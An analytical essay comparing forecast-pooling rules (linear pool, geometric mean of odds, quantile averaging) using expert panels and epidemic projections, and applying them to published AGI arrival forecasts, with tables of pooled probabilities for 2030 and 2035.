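The largest body of evidence comes from panels in which experts forecast quantities in their own fields, including calibration questions, whose answers are known or later become known. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compares three rules on 49 such panels, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Equal weighting is the ordinary linear pool. Performance weighting is a linear pool that gives more weight to experts who did well on the calibration questions.

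| | Performance weights | Equal weights | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels where a test rejects calibration at the 5% level | 3 | 2 | 28 |
| Panels where it does so at the 0.1% level | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Average informativeness | 1.01 | 0.49 | 1.03 |

Informativeness measures how concentrated a forecast is compared with a uniform background. Quantile averaging scored 1.03 and equal weighting 0.49, a difference that corresponds very roughly to ranges 40% narrower, but quantile averaging was often badly calibrated. Performance weighting was almost as informative without losing much calibration. However, this comparison favors performance weighting, because the same questions were used to set the weights and test the result.

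The test can also fail to reject poor calibration. Each expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, so 5% of the true values should fall below the first, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the last. Suppose a panel has ten questions, the most common number, and two true values fall below the 5th percentile, two above the 95th and three in each middle interval. The 90% range then contains only six of the ten true values, but the p-value is about 10% and the test doesn't reject calibration. So the two rejections for equal weighting are only weak evidence that it is well calibrated, but the 28 for quantile averaging are strong evidence against it on these panels.

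Quantile averaging failed mainly because the experts were overconfident. Only 26% of them would have passed the same test individually. Across 6,761 forecasts from these panels, the true values clustered in the experts' lowest and highest percentiles, where they would rarely fall if the experts were calibrated (Nane and Cooke, 2024, *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*).

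The later paper *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) measures how strongly experts' errors are correlated, using the percentile of each expert's distribution at which the true value fell. Across 40 panels with 698 experts, the average correlation between experts is 0.39. Ten forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. If their stated errors were also half the size of their true errors, the calculation above would give a coverage of 66% for quantile averaging and 91% for the linear pool, which fits the pattern in Cooke's panels.

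Adopting 0.39 for AGI would be a mistake, because that figure is an average over many questions in many fields. But it shows that experts with similar training and reading can overlap far less than completely. The same data show that agreement within a panel doesn't predict how well the panel performs, so a narrow spread among AGI forecasters isn't evidence that they are right.

### Epidemic forecasts

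Forecasts of the Covid-19 epidemic resemble AGI forecasts in that several teams modelled the same unfamiliar process from much the same data, and new developments could surprise them all. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) assesses 14 rounds of projections of weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Four to nine teams contributed to each round, projecting 3 to 12 months ahead.

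The hub's preferred rule was a trimmed linear pool, which drops the highest and lowest cumulative probability at each value and averages the rest. Its 95% ranges contained the true value 78% to 80% of the time, depending on the quantity, compared with 40% to 42% for the typical single model. If errors are normally distributed, 42% coverage means that the errors were about three and a half times as large as the model's 95% range implied. For the pool, they were about 1.6 times as large, so pooling removed most of the overconfidence.

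The trimmed pool also beat the untrimmed linear pool and a version of quantile averaging that takes the median forecast at each percentile. Trimming usually narrows the ranges, so it probably reduced coverage, but the score that Howerton and colleagues used also penalises wide ranges.

Pooling couldn't protect against surprises that no team had modelled. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a change in the dominant variant of the virus made the projections' assumptions badly wrong, and unforeseen variants took over after 22 weeks on average. The comparison of pooling rules used only periods when the assumptions were close to reality, so its coverage figures leave out some of the worst shared errors. The pool did worst during the Delta wave. The teams had made reasonable assumptions about how easily that variant spread, but vaccine protection waned faster than expected and people changed their behaviour.

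*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) also compares these methods, using 52 series of mortality figures. Averaging probabilities (the linear pool) was more accurate than averaging quantiles at most of the 23 probability levels, but not at the highest ones. A compromise between the two did particularly well in both tails. It averages the cumulative curves along a slanted line, between the vertical averaging of the linear pool and the horizontal averaging of quantiles. Its 50% ranges were about as good as the linear pool's, and its 95% ranges were better.

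### When quantile averaging does better

Other comparisons favour quantile averaging. *Forecast combinations* describes a 2017 study in which quantile averaging beat both the linear and logarithmic pools when individual forecasts had large biases. *CALQA* (2026), a paper on calibrating pooled forecasts, notes that averaged quantiles can be overconfident, but that in the M4 forecasting competition, averaging endpoints mostly produced ranges that were too wide. The linear pool produces even wider ranges, so on that evidence it would have done worse.

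These results conflict less than they seem to, because each average suits a different degree of overconfidence. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, quantile averaging gives a range that would contain the true date 80% of the time if each forecaster's stated uncertainty is about three quarters of their true error. The linear pool does so if it is only about a third. The epidemic models' stated uncertainty was less than a third of their typical error, so it's not surprising that a linear pool suited them. Biases that differ between forecasters also partly cancel in the average date, but the linear pool treats them as extra uncertainty and widens its range.

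The reason for the disagreement matters too. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) simulates epidemics in which the correct answer is known. Four models assume different rates of transmission, and in one version they also disagree about whether immunity wanes. If immunity doesn't wane, total cases in a population of 1,000 can't exceed 1,000. If it does, the epidemic either dies out below that number or continues until there have been between 1,500 and 2,000 cases.

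When the models disagreed about immunity, the linear pool scored better than quantile averaging for 84% of simulated outcomes. Quantile averaging put much of its probability between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, a range that few of the models' own simulations produced. But for the size of the epidemic's peak, which hardly depends on waning immunity, quantile averaging scored better for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates.

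AGI forecasters disagree in both ways. Some disagree about whether current methods can produce AGI at all, and the average of the two camps' dates may be one that neither camp considers likely. Others accept the same method and extrapolate the same trend, but measure it slightly differently. The simulation supports quantile averaging within a group whose members differ only in measurement, and a linear pool across groups that disagree about whether current methods can produce AGI.

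### Does sharpening the average help?

Average forecasts in geopolitical forecasting tournaments have been too cautious, which is the opposite of what the expert panels show. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) describes data from a tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, with about 100 to 150 questions a year. Between 17 and 34 superforecasters answered each question in the sample, and the organisers scored forecasts with the Brier score. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) reviews research of this kind and reports significant gains in accuracy from extremizing the average.

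Separate evidence is one explanation for these gains. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives another, that random errors near 0% or 100% can't cancel evenly. Suppose the right probability is 95%, or odds of 19, and two forecasters misjudge the odds by equal factors of 2.7 in opposite directions. Their forecasts of 98.1% and 87.5% average 92.8%. The geometric mean of their odds is still 95%, so a pooler who uses it has less reason to sharpen the result.

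Sharpening pooled AGI forecasts is risky. Tournament organisers can fit the amount of sharpening to hundreds of resolved questions, but someone pooling AGI forecasts would have to guess it. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* cites this extra free parameter as a reason to be sceptical of sharpening even for geopolitical questions. Superforecasters are also probably less overconfident than the experts on Cooke's panels.

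Raising the odds to a power can also move the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose the forecasters started at 40% for AGI by the end of 2035, and the geometric mean of their odds now gives 45%. Raising those odds to the power 1.5 lowers the forecast to 43%, because 45% is below 50%. But the evidence had moved the forecasters up, and multiplying their move from 40% by 1.5 in log-odds gives 48%.

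### What carries over to AGI dates

The epidemic projections extended at most a year ahead, and Cooke's panels had calibration questions with known answers. AGI forecasts may extend decades ahead, and even AGI's arrival would provide little evidence for choosing between the rules. An arrival date outside a rule's 80% range would be only 2.9 times as likely if the rule had 42% coverage as if it had 80%.

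The pooler can't infer the size of the errors from the forecasters' disagreement either. Strongly correlated forecasters agree closely even when all of them are far from the truth, so the same amount of disagreement implies larger errors when the correlation is higher. *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* shows that when three or more forecasts are combined, the estimated variance grows without limit as the correlation rises. If ten forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 years, the implied standard deviation of their average's error is 1.6 years with no correlation, 5.2 with a correlation of 0.5 and 15 with a correlation of 0.9.

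AGI forecasts also have a long tail of late dates. If the logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed, the coverage figures for the linear and logarithmic pools don't change, because those rules give the same answer whether the pooler measures time in years or in logarithms. Quantile averaging gives different answers on the two scales. For two forecasters with median waits of 4 and 36 years, averaging the years gives a median of 20 years, while averaging the logarithms gives 12.

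One extremely late forecast also moves an average of medians much further than it moves the linear pool's median, as in the earlier example of a forecaster at 2080. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, found that the median of a combined distribution was more accurate than a combination of medians in the expert panels. *Wisdom or Madness* reports an average error of 1,472 times the true value for averaged medians, 3.8 times for the median of an equally weighted pool and 2.2 times with performance weights. A few questions with tiny true values probably account for much of this gap, and errors that extreme are less likely for AGI dates.

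Rare shared errors make an 80% range miss the true date slightly more often, but they make a 99% range miss it several times as often. Suppose that ten forecasters' errors are perfectly correlated, and that there is a 10% chance that the field has misunderstood AI progress so badly that errors are four times their stated size. The averages' 80% ranges would still contain the true date about 75% of the time, but their 99% ranges would miss it 6% of the time instead of 1%.

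If there is a 20% chance that AGI never arrives, a range that covers 80% of the cases in which it does arrive covers only 64% of all cases. Anyone who publishes a range should therefore state whether it is conditional on AGI arriving.

### The cost of a range that is too wide or too narrow

Howerton and colleagues point out that using a linear pool in the wrong setting exaggerates the chance of extreme events and may lead to more drastic action than necessary, while using quantile averaging in the wrong setting can leave people unprepared. Which mistake is worse depends on the decision the forecast is meant to inform.

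Suppose a ministry must choose a date by which to have safeguards ready. Each year of readiness before AGI arrives counts as a loss of 1, and each year of AGI without safeguards counts as a loss of k. Delaying by a year reduces the loss by 1 if AGI has not arrived by then and increases it by k if it has, so the best date is the one by which the chance of arrival is 1/(1 + k). If k is 9, that is the 10th percentile. If the ten forecasters' average date is 2036, the best date is 2034 under the independence rule, 2030 under the logarithmic pool and 2028 under the linear pool.

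The table gives the ministry's expected cost when the true correlation is 0.5 and the stated errors are correct.

| Cost of a year unprepared (k) | Independence rule | Logarithmic pool, quantile averaging | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 99 | 35 | 12 | 14 |

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the ministry uses the median, which is the same under all the rules. At 3 to 1, the independence rule's narrow range does about as badly as the linear pool's wide one. At 99 to 1, the narrow range does far worse. But if the errors were actually independent and k were 9, the linear pool's wide range would lead the ministry to be ready in 2027, seven years earlier than it should be.

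A common score for ranges charges for both mistakes. For an 80% range from L to H and a true date y, the interval score that Nane and Cooke discuss is

(H − L) + 10 × (number of years by which y falls outside the range)

with lower scores being better. It adds the costs of two planners with k = 9, one worried about early arrival and the other about late arrival. These are the expected scores for the ten forecasters.

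| Situation | Independence rule | Logarithmic pool, quantile averaging | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors stated correctly, ρ = 0 | 5.5 | 12.8 | 17.7 |
| Errors stated correctly, ρ = 0.5 | 17.7 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| Errors stated correctly, ρ = 1 | 26.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Stated errors halved, ρ = 0.5 | 22.6 | 14.4 | 13.2 |

The linear pool never does better than the logarithmic pool when forecasters state their errors correctly, but it does when they are overconfident. The independence rule is by far the best if the errors are independent, and the worst in every other row.

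Scores for yes/no questions differ in how severely they penalize confident mistakes. Suppose one rule gives AGI by 2030 a 0.1% chance and another gives it 5%. Under squared-error loss, the second forecast has the better expected score if the true chance is above 2.6%. Under the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, that threshold falls to 1.3%. A pooler judged by the logarithmic score therefore has more reason to keep wide tails than one judged by squared error.

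A good score doesn't guarantee calibration. In an example from Nane and Cooke, two forecasters use the same ten probabilities of rain, from 5% to 95%, each on 100 days. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as predicted. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the others. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.17, because those forecasts separate wet days from dry ones much better. Anyone who needs an 80% range to contain the truth 80% of the time should therefore check coverage as well as the score.

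Because of the long tail, a range that is too narrow is especially harmful to people who must plan for late arrival. Suppose a foundation wants its money to last until AGI arrives, and the correct 80% range for the wait is 3.3 to 30 years, with a median of 10. Halving the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait narrows the range to 5.8 to 17.3 years. The early end moves by 2.4 years and the late end by nearly 13, so a foundation that budgeted for 17 years could run out of money long before AGI arrived.

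## What difference does the rule make to published AGI forecasts?

For five published forecasts available in late 2026, the linear pool gives a 29% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, the geometric mean of odds gives 23%, and the independence rule gives 99%. The organisations that publish pooled AGI forecasts all use averages or medians, so their choice of rule can matter less than which forecasts they include and how each forecaster defines AGI.

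### How organisations pool AGI forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Half of them give the probability that a milestone will be reached by each of three set years, and the other half give the years by which they think it 10%, 50% and 90% likely. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averages the cumulative probabilities for each year. This is a linear pool with equal weights.

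Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds on these data because, in nearly every year, many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that they alone would determine the result. Some of that certainty comes from the fitting, since a curve with only two adjustable parameters can't always match three answers. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%.

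In January 2023, eight members of Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with strong records on short-range questions, gave probabilities of AGI by 2030 that ranged from 20% to 40%, with a mean of 31% and a geometric mean of odds of 30%. They had met to discuss their predictions, and most had read the same report on AI risk, which the team discussed section by section over several weeks. They also noted that their figure for 2030 depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan. Averaging suits a group like this, whose members share so much information and could all be wrong in the same direction about Taiwan.

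Samotsvety also published an 80% interval of 2030 to 2053 for the date by which AGI is 50% likely. This interval measures only how far the eight members' median dates differ, not the range in which AGI will probably arrive. No member gave a 90% chance of AGI before 2075.

Metaculus has described its community forecast for dates as a weighted average of users' distributions, with more weight on recent ones. This is again a linear pool. Goodheart Labs runs a dashboard that combines Metaculus with two prediction markets, Manifold and Kalshi. These sources may overlap, because Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a copy of the Metaculus question with the same criteria, and its traders can look up the Metaculus forecast before they bet.

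The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median answer to each question. Like an average, a median doesn't become more confident when people repeat one another, but it leaves out much of their disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement each account for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. A linear pool's variance is the sum of these two parts, so if the same split held for AGI dates, the pool's standard deviation would be about 40% larger than a typical expert's.

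### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed ten forecasts of AGI or "transformative AI", the newest from January 2023, and pooled them in two groups using different rules. For the five explicit models, a weighted linear average gave a 27% chance by 2050 and a median of 2089. For the five judgements by people, a weighted geometric mean of odds gave a 57% chance by 2050 and a median of 2045.

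These are the five judgements.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey (2022) | 12% | 40% | 74% | 0.08 |
| Metaculus (2022) | 29% | 63% | 83% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety (2023) | 28% | 60% | 89% | 0.40 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 15% | 60% | 97% | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 0.12 |

Pooling the forecasts again with other rules shows that the choice of average matters little here. The independence rule needs a starting probability, which can come from one of the models in the review, Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors". This model estimates the chance of AGI from little more than the effort that has gone into AI research and the fact that nobody has succeeded yet, and gives 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

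| Rule | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, as reported | 25% | 57% | 88% |
| Geometric mean of odds, from the table above | 24% | 57% | 88% |
| Linear pool, same weights | 24% | 57% | 85% |
| Independence rule, each forecast counted in full | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The two averages differ by at most 3 points. The 1-point gap between the first two rows probably comes from the curves that Epoch AI fitted to each forecast before pooling.

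Curve fitting seems to have had a larger effect on the models' average. The reported average for 2030 is 8%, but the five models give 8%, 6%, 4%, 1% and 3%, so a weighted average could be 8% only if the first model had all the weight. Applying the published weights directly gives 6% by 2030, 29% by 2050 and 51% by 2100, compared with the reported 8%, 27% and 54%. The geometric mean of odds would give 6%, 24% and 51%.

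Epoch AI justified the linear average by treating each weight as the chance that a model's assumptions are correct, which works if exactly one of the models is right. But one of the five models predicts when whole-brain simulation will be possible, and another predicts when the computing power to train a sufficiently capable AI will be affordable. Both routes could work, and AGI would then arrive by the faster one. The two models give 25% and 47% chances of AGI by 2050. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds by then would be 60%, which is higher than any average of the two.

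Epoch AI set the weights by averaging eight staff members' judgments of how likely each model's assumptions were to be essentially accurate and how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated. This procedure does not lower the weight of a forecast that repeats another, although some clearly overlap. Cotra wrote the model with the highest weight and used it to derive the personal forecast in the table. Karnofsky drew on several of the models, and Samotsvety recruited members partly for their performance on Metaculus. Some Samotsvety members also gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors, so using that model as a starting probability is only a rough approximation.

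Correcting for this overlap would hardly change the averages. If Cotra and Karnofsky count as a group and each gets half their published weight, the linear pool gives 25%, 58% and 85%. The staff's disagreements about the models matter much more. Depending on whose weights are used, the models' average for 2050 ranges from 16% to 41%, while the average of the judgements ranges only from 54% to 59%.

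### A panel for late 2026

The next table brings together recent forecasts from separate sources. Every probability is for the end of the year shown.

| Forecast | Date of forecast | What counts as AGI | By 2030 | By 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 75% | 88% | 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | June 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a long Turing test and robotics | 36% | 59% | 2033 |
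| AI researchers, in Adamczewski | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 18% | 28% | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at an acceptable cost | 8% | 16% | 2054 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 7% | 14% | 2058 |

Few of these probabilities appear in the sources, so most are interpolations. Each published year is taken to mean the end of that year. The cumulative probability starts at zero when the forecasters answered, rises in a straight line between published points, and stays flat after the last point used.

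- Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. The table uses 50%, then assumes that half of the remaining probability falls by the end of 2030 and half of what is left by the end of 2035.
- In June 2026, Metaculus showed quartiles of March 2029 and June 2041 around a median of February 2033.
- The researchers' average curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional on AGI before 2100, so the table multiplies the probabilities by 80%. The medians in the table are later than the published 2047 and 2050 for the same reason. The superforecasters' row uses the experts' curve, compressed to fit their earlier median.

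The panel's oldest forecast comes from AI researchers. AI Impacts has since released a 2024 survey, described in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but Adamczewski's reanalysis covers the 2023 answers. The panel leaves out the Manifold market because it showed only an expected date, 2036, not a probability for 2030 or 2035.

### The panel under each rule

The logarithmic pool here is the geometric mean of odds at each deadline. For equal weights by group, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters count as one group, and each other forecast is its own group. The dependence range uses Neyman's model with a common correlation between 0.5 and 1. It again starts from semi-informative priors, which are 6% by 2030 and an interpolated 7% by 2035.

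| Rule | By 2030 | By 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 29% | 41% | 2041 |
| Logarithmic pool | 23% | 40% | 2040 |
| Linear pool, equal weights by group | 34% | 47% | 2037 |
| Envelope | 7% to 75% | 14% to 88% | 2027 to 2058 |
| Dependence range | 23% to 46% | 40% to 74% | 2031 to 2040 |
| Independence rule | 99% | over 99.9% | before 2030 |

The linear and logarithmic pools differ by 6 points for 2030 and by 1 point for 2035. Grouping has a similar effect, and whether it raises or lowers the figure depends on which forecasters are grouped. Treating the institute's two panels as one group raises the figure for 2030 because both gave low probabilities. Someone who thought Metaculus forecasters closely follow Lifland and colleagues might group those two as well, which would lower the figure from 34% to 27%.

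The pooled forecast depends more on which forecasters are included than on which average is used. Removing Lifland and colleagues lowers the linear pool for 2030 from 29% to 17%. Removing the institute's experts instead raises it to 34%, and removing its superforecasters as well raises it to 43%. The interpolation for Lifland and colleagues matters less. If none of their remaining probability fell between 2028 and the end of 2030, the pool would still be 24%.

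Their forecast for automated AI researchers also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the one for white-collar work presumably does too. If a pooler assigned a 20% chance to a slowdown that delayed AGI beyond 2030, the 75% forecast would become 60%, and the linear pool would be 26%.

The dependence range relies on a starting probability that none of these forecasters stated. The next table compares the values above with those for starting probabilities of 20% by 2030 and 30% by 2035.

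| Common correlation | By 2030, starting at 6% | By 2030, starting at 20% | By 2035, starting at 7% | By 2035, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 24% | 53% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 25% | 74% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 28% | 95% | 56% |
| 0 | 99% | 38% | over 99.9% | 79% |

With a starting probability of 20%, dependence matters little for 2030, because the forecasts above and below 20% nearly cancel out. With a starting probability of 30%, the effect reverses, and the independence rule gives only 7%. The five forecasts then count, on average, as evidence against AGI by 2030, and treating them as independent strengthens that evidence. Someone who corrects for correlation without considering the starting probability could therefore adjust the pooled forecast in the wrong direction.

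### What the forecasters share

The clearest common input is research by METR, which measures AI systems' time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that they can complete at a given success rate. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) called the trend in time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic then had the most influence on the same group's November forecasts.

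The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists could also see METR's data. The survey that asked them about AGI also asked what time horizon AI would reach by the end of 2026 at an 80% success rate. The longest time horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. Most panellists may have answered before seeing that result.

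This timing matters because the panel combines forecasts from before and after a series of surprises. In early 2026, Kokotajlo expected companies to have an "automated coder" by late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His median date moved to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 in August. The institute's panellists might also have given earlier dates in November than they did in May. Part of the panel's spread therefore reflects when people answered rather than disagreement or separate evidence.

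Lifland and colleagues influence one another directly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, when estimating in August how quickly AI's effect on coding speed was doubling. The group also used three methods to predict when an automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding speed and company revenue, and were encouraged that all three gave similar dates. However, each method only sets how much effective computing power an automated coder would need. The rest of the model is the same, so agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate models.

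Even forecasters who share this much can disagree about late dates. In August, the three authors' medians for the arrival of the automated coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, but the dates by which they gave it a 90% chance of arriving ranged from April 2030 to October 2070. Since they publish their reasoning together, this 40-year gap probably reflects different judgements about how progress might stall.

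Some people also contribute to more than one source. According to 80,000 Hours, Lifland was one of Samotsvety's leaders before working on *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that includes its own forecasts. Todd, who compared forecasters' records in October 2026, is also a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. One member has little effect on a large panel's median, but forecasts listed under different names may share contributors.

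These links make it implausible that the panel's correlation is near zero. They don't show whether the correlation is 0.3 or 0.8, because none of the sources reports how much a forecast would have changed without the shared evidence.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

Comparing the same group's answers to different questions gives a rough idea of how much the question affects the forecast. In June 2026, Metaculus also showed a forecast for "weakly general" AI, an easier standard, with a median of June 2028, compared with February 2033 for general AI. Interpolating between the quartiles gives a 67% chance of weakly general AI by the end of 2030, compared with 36% for general AI. That 31-point difference is nearly half the distance between the panel's lowest and highest forecasts for 2030.

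The dates AI researchers gave differed even more between two standards that sound almost the same. Their average 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2110. 80,000 Hours objects that occupations are just bundles of tasks. If so, most of the gap reflects how people responded to the wording, not a real difference between the two milestones. Adamczewski combines the two questions and takes the median forecast, which reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

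The format of a question can matter as much as its wording. Researchers asked when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave a median of 20 years. Those asked how likely this was within set periods gave a median of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists such framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimistic researchers are overrepresented.

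Changing the definition of AGI changes the pooled forecast more than changing the averaging method does. If the panel used the researchers' forecast for occupations instead of tasks, its linear pool for 2030 would fall from 29% to 26%. If it used the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI instead of general AI, the pool would instead rise to 35%.

Yet different definitions can't easily explain the widest gap in the panel. Lifland and colleagues require AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard of ability than the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet they give a much earlier date. The institute's conditions about cost, commercial availability and the panel's agreement would add some delay, but probably not thirty years. Its experts also disagree widely about narrower events. In 2025, a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve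 or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave at most 30%.

The institute's AGI question asks panellists to forecast whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so they may expect AGI to arrive some years before that agreement. An earlier question asked what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute changed its report after critics pointed out that these shares were not probabilities. In the revised report, the average expert predicts that 23% of panellists will say AI in 2030 most closely matches the rapid scenario. Pooling that 23% with other groups' probabilities would combine a predicted vote share with forecasts of an event.

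A pooler can reduce these problems by choosing one definition and adjusting each forecast to it before applying any rule. If the chosen definition is AI that can do all white-collar work, the robotics test in the Metaculus question is an extra requirement. If the pooler thinks the test adds two years, moving the Metaculus curve two years earlier raises its probability for 2030 from 36% to 49%, and the linear pool's from 29% to 31%. The two years are a guess, but leaving the forecast unadjusted assumes that the test adds no delay.
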